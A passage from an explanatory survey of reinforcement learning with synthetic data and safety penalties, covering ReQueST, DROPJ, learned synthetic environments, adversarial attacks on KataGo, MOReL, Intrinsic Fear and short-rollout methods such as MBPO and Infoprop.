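J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) scores how useful a label would be and λ is the weight on realism. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J and generate a separate trajectory with each. One favours trajectories on which the networks disagree. Another favours high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model overrates. A third favours low predicted reward, which adds unsafe examples, and the last favours trajectories unlike those already labelled.

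For example, a car drifting onto the grass might have J = 2 and log p = −5, while a car jumping across the map might have J = 6 and log p = −50. With λ = 0, the optimiser picks the jump. With λ = 0.1, J + λ log p is 1.5 for the drift and 1 for the jump, so the optimiser picks the drift.

In ReQueST, a wrong label on a synthetic state can't spread by bootstrapping, because the planner adds up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps without estimating the value of the last state. The label can still distort the predicted rewards of similar states, as in the example with the blurred stairs.

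### When unrealistic queries helped

In the 2D navigation task, an agent on a square must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. Agents that gathered their own data in the training environment rarely came near the trap. Their reward models detected no unsafe states, and the agents failed in 75 per cent of tests. ReQueST's reward model detected all unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap, but it did not always reach the goal. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) reports a success rate of roughly 60 to 80 per cent.

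These queries were highly unrealistic because each was a single step from the lower left corner to any point the optimiser chose, while the real agent could move only 0.01 of the square's width per step. With λ = 0, the optimiser could propose a jump straight into the trap. The label was still correct because it depended only on where the step ended, and every point on the square is a valid position.

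Synthetic states need to be more realistic in Car Racing, a video game seen from above, because most arrangements of pixels do not show a possible scene. Even with a high λ, Reddy and colleagues at first got incomprehensible trajectories. They then started each trajectory from a real image and restricted the later states to what the learned dynamics could produce. The strictest setting, λ = ∞, worked best. It lets the optimiser choose only the actions, and the dynamics model produces every later state. ReQueST's agent collected a reward of up to about 1,700, compared with less than 1,000 for agents whose reward models learned from real driving. Of the four kinds of query, removing those with low predicted reward reduced performance most, because they supplied the rare examples of leaving the road.

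A third test used handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 for training and 0 to 4 for testing. An intermediate λ did best, but the generative model had seen all ten digits, so the test digits were new only to the classifier.

The comparison of λ values is limited evidence because Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that λ = 0 should succeed and λ = ∞ should fail, and they tried no other values there. When they tested navigation and digit recognition under the same conditions as training, real data worked as well as ReQueST's synthetic data or better. So unusual states helped when the agent would later face situations that its training environment seldom produced. Simulated users also provided all the labels, so the experiments did not measure how often a real person would misjudge a strange image.

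### Labels from people in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. An agent with a first-person view has to eat three apples, one behind a gate, on a platform with no walls. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the dynamics model. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving feedback on videos from that model. For each video, a contractor drew a curve of the reward over time, with negative values when the agent was close to the edge.

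The first 500 videos came from random actions. The optimiser then produced 200 more by changing the actions to maximise or minimise the predicted reward. As in Car Racing, it could not alter the images directly, so the dynamics model determined how realistic they were.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent's. The ordinary agent ate all three but fell more than 900 times even in its best run. It had a penalty of 1 for each fall, and penalties of 5 or 10 stopped it from learning the task. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues supplemented the reward that came from people with a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the curves alone would have taught the agent to stand next to one.

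They also removed every trajectory that contained a fall, retrained the dynamics model and collected new feedback. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is probably because the safe trajectories still included states near the edge, and the contractors gave those states negative rewards. The agent could therefore learn to keep away from the edge without any example of a fall.

This only works if danger has visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor. The state is safe until the gripper opens, and then the cup breaks almost at once. They suggest a dynamics model might learn about such drops from plastic cups.

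Realistic simulations had a drawback here too, because only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten. When contractors used the original three labels instead of curves, the reward model had almost no examples of success, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. A curve that rises as the agent approaches an apple gives information even in clips where no apple is eaten.

### Other ways to choose the states

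Later methods mostly ask people to compare trajectories instead of scoring them. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced *MoP-RL*, which uses a learned dynamics model to generate the trajectories people compare. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* does the same when all the environment data were recorded beforehand.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object that ReQueST and MoP-RL keep a person waiting while a slow optimiser prepares each new set of queries. In their method, DROPJ, the person plays Car Racing inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately drives off the road. The person knows which failures matter and can steer towards them, while the simulator keeps the images close to the real driving it was trained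 on. In tests with real users, DROPJ greatly reduced the computation needed and sometimes improved the final driving.

The person then compares pairs of clips and marks whether each is safe. If exactly one clip is safe, it wins automatically. The reward model learns from a number μ between 0 and 1, which is higher the more strongly the person prefers the first clip. In an example Kazantzidis and colleagues give, μ is 1 if the second clip is unsafe and 0.75 if the first is merely better. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the best fit for a single pair is

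R₁ − R₂ = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

For μ = 0.75, this reward gap is 1.1. For μ = 1, no finite gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. When both clips are unsafe, μ is 0.5 and the model gets no information about which is worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the safety labels could make driving safer, but sometimes reduced performance or worsened another aspect of safety.

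They recommend including past or staged failures in the simulator's data, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. This advice differs from the result with safe trajectories in the 3D world but is compatible with it. A simulator's data may not need failures if people can label the approach to danger, but a player who wants to show a collision needs a simulator that can depict one.

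*PRIMT* (2025) takes a trajectory that won a comparison, has a language model write worse versions of it, and keeps only those whose states and actions differ little from the original. Because most of each pair is identical, the reward model can attribute the preference to the edited steps. Flaws that both versions share cannot explain the preference. The edit may still introduce a new flaw, and limiting its size does not ensure that the result is physically possible.

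### Training environments that do not resemble the task

ReQueST needs believable states because a person has to judge them. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the person and judged a synthetic environment only by how well it trains agents. A neural network with weights ψ takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. Two loops adjust it:

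- The inner loop trains a new agent entirely inside the synthetic environment.
- The outer loop tests that agent in the real task and shifts ψ towards versions whose agents scored well.

This procedure does not train the network to predict real states or rewards correctly. On the CartPole balancing task, agents needed about 6,800 training steps on average in the synthetic environments, compared with 16,900 in the real one. Ten agents trained in one of these synthetic environments scored 199.3 on average in the real task, close to the maximum of 200, even though they met states and rewards there that they had rarely seen in training. The synthetic rewards were more varied than the real ones, so the agents got more guidance at each step.

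In the corridor, an agent can learn the right behaviour from a false environment. Suppose a synthetic version gives a reward of 1 for every step right and −1 for every step left. The values of A, B and C become 2.71, 1.9 and 1, instead of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Two of the three are wrong, but stepping right is still the best action everywhere, and the agent can learn this in one walk instead of three. If steps left had a reward of 0, pacing between A and B would have a value of 5.26, and the agent would never reach the goal. The outer loop would give that version a score of 0 and move away from it.

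The test in the real task therefore makes unrealistic states acceptable here, but it requires many real episodes. Each round of the outer loop tested 16 agents for 10 episodes each, so the 50 rounds that often sufficed took 8,000 real episodes. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that building a synthetic environment takes more real interaction than training one agent directly, so it saves interaction only when it trains many agents. The method also offers no safe way to learn about danger, because early versions of the synthetic environment produce bad agents that then have to act in the real task.

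Which states were useful also depended on the learner. When Ferreira and colleagues kept the agents' settings fixed during the search, agents with other settings learned poorly in the resulting environments. Varying them solved this, and the environments also worked for a close relative of the original algorithm. They did not transfer reliably to TD3, a different kind of algorithm. The approach has not been shown to work on hard tasks, since 16 parallel workers were too few for the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

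### Unusual positions with real outcomes

In the board game Go, a developer can set up a strange position and let the rules determine what follows. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learns by playing against itself. Researchers trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version in 97 per cent of games by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly considered safe. Such groups rarely arose in ordinary self-play.

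*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that from December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-written positions based on this attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo plays each game from these positions to the end.

An invented label of "lost" would have been misleading, because a player who sees the threat can often defend the ring. A finished game provides an actual result, but that result can still be a poor measure of the position if both sides overlook the same threat.

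The original adversary never beat the retrained program. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against later versions. "Visits" in the table measure how much KataGo searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the special positions | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
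| May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | further retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows involve different adversaries and amounts of search, so they do not show a steady trend. But the May 2024 version had trained on positions from both attacks on its predecessor and still lost most games to a larger ring. Human players can easily handle all the variations on the ring attack. KataGo had learned to defend the positions it practised without learning how to defend against ring attacks in general, much like the Amidar agents that failed after small changes to the board.

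Tseng and colleagues also tried to broaden KataGo's training. For nine rounds, they trained an adversary against KataGo and then retrained KataGo, with 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary. With enough search, each version usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The final adversary still won 42 per cent of games against the final version at 65,536 visits of search. A separately trained adversary won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness.

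"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" suggests that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough to defend KataGo. The rules of Go determine the result of every game, but somebody has to find the positions that KataGo still misjudges. In the paper's nine-round experiment, training adversaries to find them took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

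## Penalties that end simulated episodes at unknown or unsafe states

Designers sometimes deliberately add invented endings with a penalty to an agent's training, to keep the agent away from states where a model's predictions are unreliable or where the agent would cause harm. The penalty lowers the value of real states, as the invented failures in the corridor did. Whether it helps depends on what lies beyond the penalised step and whether the agent could ever go there and find out.

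R-MAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, assumes that unfamiliar states give the highest possible reward until the agent has visited them often enough to learn otherwise. In contrast, the model-based offline reinforcement learning method in *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sends the simulated agent from any unknown combination of state and action to an absorbing state called HALT, where it receives a penalty at every step.

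Suppose an agent in the corridor knows cells A and B but has never stepped right from B. The highest possible reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. R-MAX assigns the unknown step a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent takes it, finds C and soon reaches the goal. MOReL with a penalty of 1 per step assigns it 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the agent stays in A and B and earns 0, although the step's true value is 0.9. If B led to a pit instead, the MOReL agent would stay out, while the R-MAX agent would have to fall in to learn about it.

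Both values are wrong. The R-MAX agent corrects its error by acting on it, but MOReL cannot do this because it is for offline learning.

### How MOReL decides what is unknown

MOReL trains a dynamics model on the recorded data and classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. In the theoretical version, a pair is known if the model's distribution over next states is guaranteed to be within α of the true one in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Without that guarantee, a pair is unknown even if the model happens to be right about it.

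Computing that distance requires the true environment, so the practical version uses disagreement between learned models instead. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks with different random starting weights and different orderings of the training data. The discrepancy for a state-action pair is the largest distance between any two of the four predictions. The threshold is the mean discrepancy over the recorded data plus β standard deviations, where β is tuned for each data set.

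When a simulated step exceeds the threshold, the rollout ends with a large negative reward. This reward is 50 below the lowest one in the data for the one-legged Hopper robot and 100 below for the four-legged Ant.

### What the penalty guarantees

MOReL's central theorem compares a policy's value in the penalised model with its value in the real environment. Let rewards lie between −R and R, let the penalty be R per step, and suppose the model has the right starting states. Then

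V_real − m − (2R/(1 − γ)) E[γ^T] ≤ V_model ≤ V_real + m

where m = 2γRα/(1 − γ)² allows for the model's errors on known pairs. T is the *hitting time*, the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. E[γ^T] is the average of γ^T over possible runs, and it is 0 if the policy never takes an unknown action.

The right-hand inequality ensures that a policy that does well in the penalised model cannot do much worse in reality. The left-hand one limits how far the penalty can undervalue a good policy. Its proof compares runs of the same policy in both environments. Apart from the model's errors, the two runs match until the policy takes an unknown action. After that, the penalised run earns −R/(1 − γ) and the real one earns at most R/(1 − γ). The difference is therefore at most 2R/(1 − γ), and discounting this bound over T steps gives the last term.

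With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from −100 to 100. A policy that enters an unknown state after 10 steps can lose up to 181 points in the model. The maximum loss falls to 73 points if it enters after 100 steps, and to 1.3 after 500.

The guarantee requires a very accurate model. At the same discount factor, m is 19,800 times α, so if the model may misplace 1 per cent of the probability, m is 198, nearly the whole range of possible values. The experiments do not measure α. The theorem therefore explains why the penalty's effect is in the right direction, but it cannot be used to certify any particular trained robot.

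A corollary applies the result to the policy MOReL learns. As the data grow, the gap in performance between this policy and the best possible one comes to depend on the best policy's hitting time, apart from any planning error. The penalty doesn't add to this gap if the best policy stays within known states.

If the recorded data leave out moves that a good policy needs, some loss may be unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct a chain of states whose only reward is at the far end. The recorded data omit most of the moves leading there, so an agent starting at the beginning cannot tell from the data which of three actions leads forward. They use this example to prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on MOReL's dependence on missing data by more than a logarithmic factor.

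### Results with simulated robots

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on 20 data sets, five for each of four simulated robots, with five random seeds per data set. MOReL had the highest average return on 12 data sets, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. It led on every Hopper and Ant data set but on none of the HalfCheetah ones. The researchers chose its settings by running policies in the real simulator, as earlier work had done, although a developer with only offline data could not do this.

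They compared MOReL with MOPO and CQL on the D4RL collection. MOPO, which appeared at about the same time as MOReL, subtracts a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty instead of ending the rollout at a threshold. CQL uses no model and lowers the value estimates of actions that are missing from the data. Each score in the table below is an average over four data sets.

| Robot | MOReL | MOPO | CQL |
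|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| All three | 64.4 | 36.6 | 54.9 |

MOReL's advantage came entirely from the two robots that can fall over. The MOPO and CQL figures come from those methods' own papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

To isolate the penalty's effect, Kidambi and colleagues also trained agents in the same kind of model without any safeguard. These agents often did as well as the best model-free methods of the time, so they could learn something useful without the penalty. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, their performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates, while MOReL's agents improved almost steadily. The drop suggests that the agents without a safeguard had begun to exploit the model's errors.

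The penalty can only protect an agent from errors that the uncertainty test detects, so its value can depend on how the models were trained. In *Minimax Model Learning*, Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021) combined the same MOReL-style penalty with models trained in three different ways, on a simulated inverted pendulum. With few recorded trajectories, models trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method, produced policies worse than the one that had gathered the data. Voloshin and colleagues suspect that these models were overconfident outside the data and that the agent exploited this. Models trained with their own loss, which accounts for the different states a new policy might visit, did well even with little data.

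### How large a safety penalty must be

MOReL penalises unknown states, which may be harmless. In other cases, the designer knows which states are bad, such as a robot lying on the ground, and uses the model to predict them before they happen. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large the penalty for such states has to be.

Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is close and fast enough, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call such a state *irrecoverable* because every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation, though none has occurred yet. The designer lists only the violations, because identifying irrecoverable states requires knowing the dynamics. In their theory, they assume that a violation follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable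 state. For the car, H* depends on how long it takes to stop.

Each violation becomes an absorbing state that pays −C per step. The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain on the way there. An unsafe action earns at most r_max for H* steps and −C from then on, which gives a total of

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ)

A safe action lets the agent stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore always has the higher value if

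C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the minimum penalties are modest:

| Longest delay before a violation, H* | C must exceed | Value of the terminal state, −C/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.106 | −10.6 |
| 50 steps | 0.653 | −65 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | −173 |

In the first row, an agent could collect up to 9.56 in the ten steps before the violation. The terminal value of −10.6, discounted over ten steps, cancels this gain. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent has more time to collect rewards and the penalty is more heavily discounted.

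Adding a constant to every reward also changes the minimum C. If the same rewards are shifted to run from −1 to 0, C must exceed 1.106 at H* = 10, and the terminal value falls to about −111. If they run from 1 to 2, the formula gives a negative number, so ending the episode with no penalty is enough. Many walking tasks include a constant bonus for staying upright, which has a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus in their experiments so that the ordinary reward would not already encode safety.

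The formula assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent knows its dynamics. Thomas and colleagues extend the result to a model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent can use the lowest value among the states in the set for its target. If some action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) under this worst-case rule, the action with the highest value is safe. Far from the data, the set would have to be large, so possibly no action would reach that threshold.

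Thomas and colleagues' practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, is based on MBPO and simulates ten steps ahead with an ensemble of networks. It recalculates the penalty C after each episode from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. It averages the targets across the networks instead of taking the worst one. They found that averaging worked better, probably because the worst-case rule was too conservative and harmed exploration. So the theorem covers a more cautious algorithm than the one they tested.

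They compared it with ordinary MBPO and four model-free safety methods on Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a version of HalfCheetah that must not touch the ground with its head, using five seeds per algorithm. Their agents earned similar or better returns than the model-free methods with far fewer violations. MBPO also learned quickly but committed more violations. In a separate test with fixed values of C, larger penalties substantially reduced violations but slowed learning of the task.

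The agents did not avoid every violation. At the start of training, an agent has little data from which to predict a fall, and even later it may fail to predict one. A larger penalty can make the agent keep a greater distance from the falls its model predicts, but it cannot help with the others.

Thomas and colleagues also sketch, but do not test, an extension to random environments. In such environments, even the safest action may risk a violation, so increasing C lowers the value of safe actions as well as unsafe ones.

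### Penalising the approach to a catastrophe

An agent can also learn a danger signal from its own accidents. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, developed such a signal because agents that had learned to avoid a catastrophe later forgot about it. As an agent stops having accidents, they make up less and less of its training data. The network's estimates for those states then drift until the policy leads back to them. A large penalty for accidents doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the replay buffer along with the accident.

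To demonstrate the problem, Lipton and colleagues built Adventure Seeker, in which an agent moves left or right on a hill. The agent's reward equals its height, but it dies if it goes over the edge at either end. A DQN agent quickly learned to stay on the hill. With more training, it began always moving right, towards higher rewards, until it went over the edge.

Intrinsic Fear adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow state s within a few steps. It works as follows:

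1. After a catastrophe, the agent saves the preceding k states as dangerous, where k is the *fear radius*. It saves earlier states from the episode as safe.
2. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so dangerous ones never become rare in its data.
3. The agent subtracts λF(s′) from the ordinary Q-learning target for a step to s′. If the step ends the episode, the target is the reward minus λ.
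4. The *fear factor* λ rises gradually from 0 to its full size during the first part of training.

This method applies an artificial penalty to real states from which the agent might still have escaped. Phasing in the penalty gradually made training more stable with large fear factors. It also delays the full penalty until the agent has some experience.

The fear radius has to be long enough to leave time to react. In early Cart-Pole tests with a short radius, some runs lasted for millions of steps while others had many accidents. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, which was too late. In the good runs, it often output probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, which let the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues then set the radius to 20. In Thomas and colleagues' terms, a radius shorter than H* may mark only irrecoverable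 states, where no action can avoid the accident.

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward this penalty can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy visits the danger zone with probability at most ε, then a policy that is optimal with the penalty earns at most λε less average reward per step than the best policy.

Lipton and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for Atari games, so with ε = 0.01 the loss is at most 0.005. They set λ to 40 for Adventure Seeker, where the loss could be as much as 0.4 with the same ε. The bound therefore guarantees little if the penalty is large or the best policy has to operate close to danger. In their example, a robot barber gets more reward for a closer shave. If the best shave requires keeping the blade near the point where it would cut the customer, ε may be close to 1. A second theorem allows for mistakes by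 the fear model and shows that the loss they cause shrinks as the model gets more data.

In Adventure Seeker, all agents with Intrinsic Fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Simply replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary DQN. The Atari results were more varied:

- In Asteroids, the agents earned more and lost fewer lives.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, DQN never scored in the time allowed, and the agents with Intrinsic Fear learned to cross.
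- In Seaquest, the agents earned more but lost lives about as often as before.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents may have found it worthwhile to trade lives for points. The fear factor λ was only 0.5 in that game, and the method does not ensure that λ exceeds what the agent can gain from taking a risk.

### When avoiding the unknown is enough

A penalty on unfamiliar states can produce good behaviour even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recorded data, many of them with the true rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On several Hopper data sets, agents trained on these false rewards did better than the policy that gathered the data, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true rewards.

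Li and colleagues explain this with two facts. Offline methods usually penalise actions that lead outside the data, so the agent learns to stay within the data for as long as possible. They call this tendency the *survival instinct*. In many data sets, staying there for long happens to require good behaviour. A Hopper recording, for example, stops when the robot falls, so only a robot that keeps its balance can follow the data for long.

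One example is a grid with a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. The recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. An offline agent trained on any of the three false rewards still went to the key, because that is the only place where it can stay within the data indefinitely. An agent that only imitated the recorded actions failed.

Li and colleagues prove that, for a range of methods including MOReL and MOPO, a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises whatever reward the data contain, subject to staying within the states and actions the data cover. If every policy that meets this constraint is good, the reward has little effect on how well the agent behaves.

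The effect depended strongly on the data:

- On Hopper and Walker2d data where longer episodes had higher returns, the more strongly pessimistic methods generally did well with false rewards.
- On the mixed data from agents in training, there were many ways to stay within the data, some of them bad, and false rewards usually reduced performance.
- On HalfCheetah, all episodes have the same length. Outside the expert data, agents with false rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

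This may partly explain why MOReL did well on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah. The halt penalty helps with the task only on the first two, where leaving the states covered by the data often means losing balance. However, Li and colleagues did not train MOReL on false rewards, and MOReL also scored 93.6 on the mixed Hopper data, where this bias is weaker.

The same mechanism can keep an agent safe. Deleting unsafe states from the data has much the same effect as penalising them, because a pessimistic agent avoids states that are missing from its data. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a safety cost from a safety benchmark's data sets, then ran two ordinary offline methods on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised safety methods, although the researchers call these results preliminary. On the tasks that involve moving in a circle, the agents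 still incurred high costs, as other methods did.

This protection works only if the data cover a safe way to act. Li and colleagues also warn that data can be biased against what the user wants. If the recorded behaviour is bad and the good behaviour is missing from the data, a pessimistic agent will learn the wrong behaviour even from correct rewards.

### When the penalty makes the agent too cautious

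Kidambi and colleagues varied MOReL's threshold on Hopper to show what happens when the test labels too much or too little as unknown. They ended simulated episodes at unknown states but set the penalty to zero. The table gives each threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement found in the recorded data.

| Threshold | Value in the penalised model | Value in the real simulator |
|---|---|---|
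| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No test | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With the strictest threshold, the model undervalued the policy by 767 points, and the robot earned 42 per cent less than with the best threshold. Without a threshold, the model overvalued the policy by 846 points. The best threshold was the largest disagreement in the data, which also worked best for NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' long-rollout method.

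A strict threshold also makes learning harder. Rollouts end abruptly in many places, so a small change in the policy can cause a large jump in the simulated return. Kidambi and colleagues recommend loosening the threshold if the policy fails to improve in the model, and tightening it if the model greatly overestimates the policy's real return. A developer can check for the first problem offline, but checking for the second requires running the policy in the real environment.

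A penalty of zero worked in these experiments because Hopper earns positive rewards for progress, and ending an episode early takes away the rewards that would have followed. On most of the walking tasks, the size of the penalty hardly mattered as long as the assigned reward was not positive. This may not hold for tasks where every step gives a negative reward. In those tasks, a final reward of zero can make unknown states attractive, as it made falling attractive in Kobayashi's pendulum tests.

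Even a well-chosen threshold cannot make up for missing data. When the data came from random actions instead of a partly trained policy, MOReL's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant. The random data contain little of what a good policy would do, so MOReL may classify much of that behavior as unknown.

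## Methods that limit the damage

A halt penalty lowers value estimates on purpose. Developers who only want more training data have a different aim, because they want the estimates for real states to stay accurate. They can act when they generate the synthetic data, when they label it, when they update the policy, or when they decide whether to admit a transition into training. (Multi-step predecessor models and RAVL change the value update itself.)

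### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO keeps simulated states close to real ones by running many short rollouts, each of which starts from a state in the replay buffer and stops after k steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method so that the length of the simulation would not depend on the length of the task. Earlier methods often simulated from the task's starting states, and researchers had to shorten the benchmark tasks because prediction errors built up.

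Janner and colleagues derive a bound on how much worse a policy can do in reality than in such rollouts. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the current policy and the one that gathered the data, and ε_m the model's error on the states the current policy visits. If rewards are at most r_max, the bound simplifies to

(2r_max/(1 − γ)) × [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m]

The first term arises because rollouts start from states the old policy chose, and it shrinks as k increases. Going from k to k + 1 simulated steps removes γ^k ε_π from the first term and adds ε_m to the second, so simulation helps only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 11 steps for ε_m = 0.09 and 69 steps for ε_m = 0.05.

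The bound is also loose. When r_max is 1, no return can exceed 100, but at ε_m = 0.05 and k = 69 the bound allows a shortfall of about 1,690. It can be used to rank rollout lengths, but it guarantees nothing about a policy unless both errors are tiny.

A developer usually knows the model's error only on the old policy's states. In the bound for that case, each simulated step adds ε_m + 2ε_π, which is always more than the step removes, so the best rollout length k is 0, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues justify using it by measuring how its error grows as the policy changes. They found that the error grew more slowly when the model had trained on more data. The case for short rollouts therefore depends on this measurement as well as on the theorem.

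In experiments with five runs per task, MBPO performed as well on the four-legged Ant after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, SAC did not match MBPO when it made as many updates using only real data. MBPO did best on Hopper when rollouts grew from 1 step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Training on 200-step rollouts worked less well, even though the model was accurate enough to produce them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

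This seems to contradict the offline results of Sims and colleagues and of Ni and colleagues, where short rollouts caused the problem. The results probably differ because MBPO's agent keeps acting in the real environment and can visit the states where its rollouts end. The bound compares returns and does not cover errors in the critic, such as untrained values at those states.

### The share of real data

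Developers can also reserve part of each training batch for real transitions. Janner and colleagues published an algorithm that updates the policy on simulated data alone, but the version that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran included about 5 per cent real data.

A fixed share of real data dilutes a repeated error but does not remove it. In the earlier example of an action worth 1 that the simulator always gives a target of −10, 5 per cent real data left the estimate at −9.45. With 50 per cent, the estimate would settle at −4.5. It becomes positive only above 91 per cent, so a share large enough to protect the agent from a bad model leaves little room for simulated data.

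Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied the ratio of synthetic to real data on two standing tasks, one with a hopping robot and one with a humanoid. The more synthetic data each batch contained, the worse the final policy was. MBPO's model was faulty on both tasks, so the result does not carry over to tasks where the model predicts well. One alternative to a fixed ratio is Lai and colleagues' automatic schedule, which increased the share of real data during training.

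### Filtering and cutting off uncertain rollouts

MBPO treats all its simulated transitions alike. *When to Trust Your Data* (2024) argues that a simulated point far from the real data can have a large error, which then passes to the next point in the rollout. The paper therefore adds a filter to Dyna-style training. MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), limits the length of each rollout to keep it in a region where the model is accurate enough. If an agent's performance on these rollouts improves by more than a constant C in the model, the paper's theorem guarantees that it also improves under the real dynamics. C depends on how broadly the developer defines the region.

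*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) changes the predictions as well as the cut-off. MBPO picks one of its networks at random for each simulated step, so the predicted states vary both because the environment may be random and because the networks disagree for lack of data. The simulation should include only the variation that comes from the environment.

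Suppose the real next state has a variance of 1 around its mean, and the networks' disagreement adds a variance of 3. MBPO's predictions then have a variance of 4 and spread twice as widely as real outcomes. Infoprop, a newer method, treats each prediction as a noisy measurement of the real next state. It moves the prediction three quarters of the way back to the mean, which reduces the variance to 4/16 = 0.25. It then adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.75, which brings the total back to the real variance of 1.

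The added noise also indicates how much the model's ignorance has blurred the prediction. Infoprop measures this loss of information at every step and stops a rollout in either of two cases:

- The loss at a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the losses on real data.
- The accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, roughly what 100 of the model's most precise predictions would add up to.

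On Hopper, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA. Its simulated data still followed the real data more closely, although the published comparison shows only one of the robot's state variables. On several simulated robots, Infoprop's agents learned at least as well as MACURA's and much better than MBPO's.

Training was unstable on the humanoid, even though the synthetic data was more accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits and loses its ability to learn, and note that long rollouts quickly change the contents of the training buffer.

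Infoprop assumes that the networks are right on average wherever it uses them, so it can miss an error they share. The filters that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested missed such an error before FTFL repaired the model. Cutting off a rollout can also create another edge-of-reach state.

### Keeping imagined costs out of the reward

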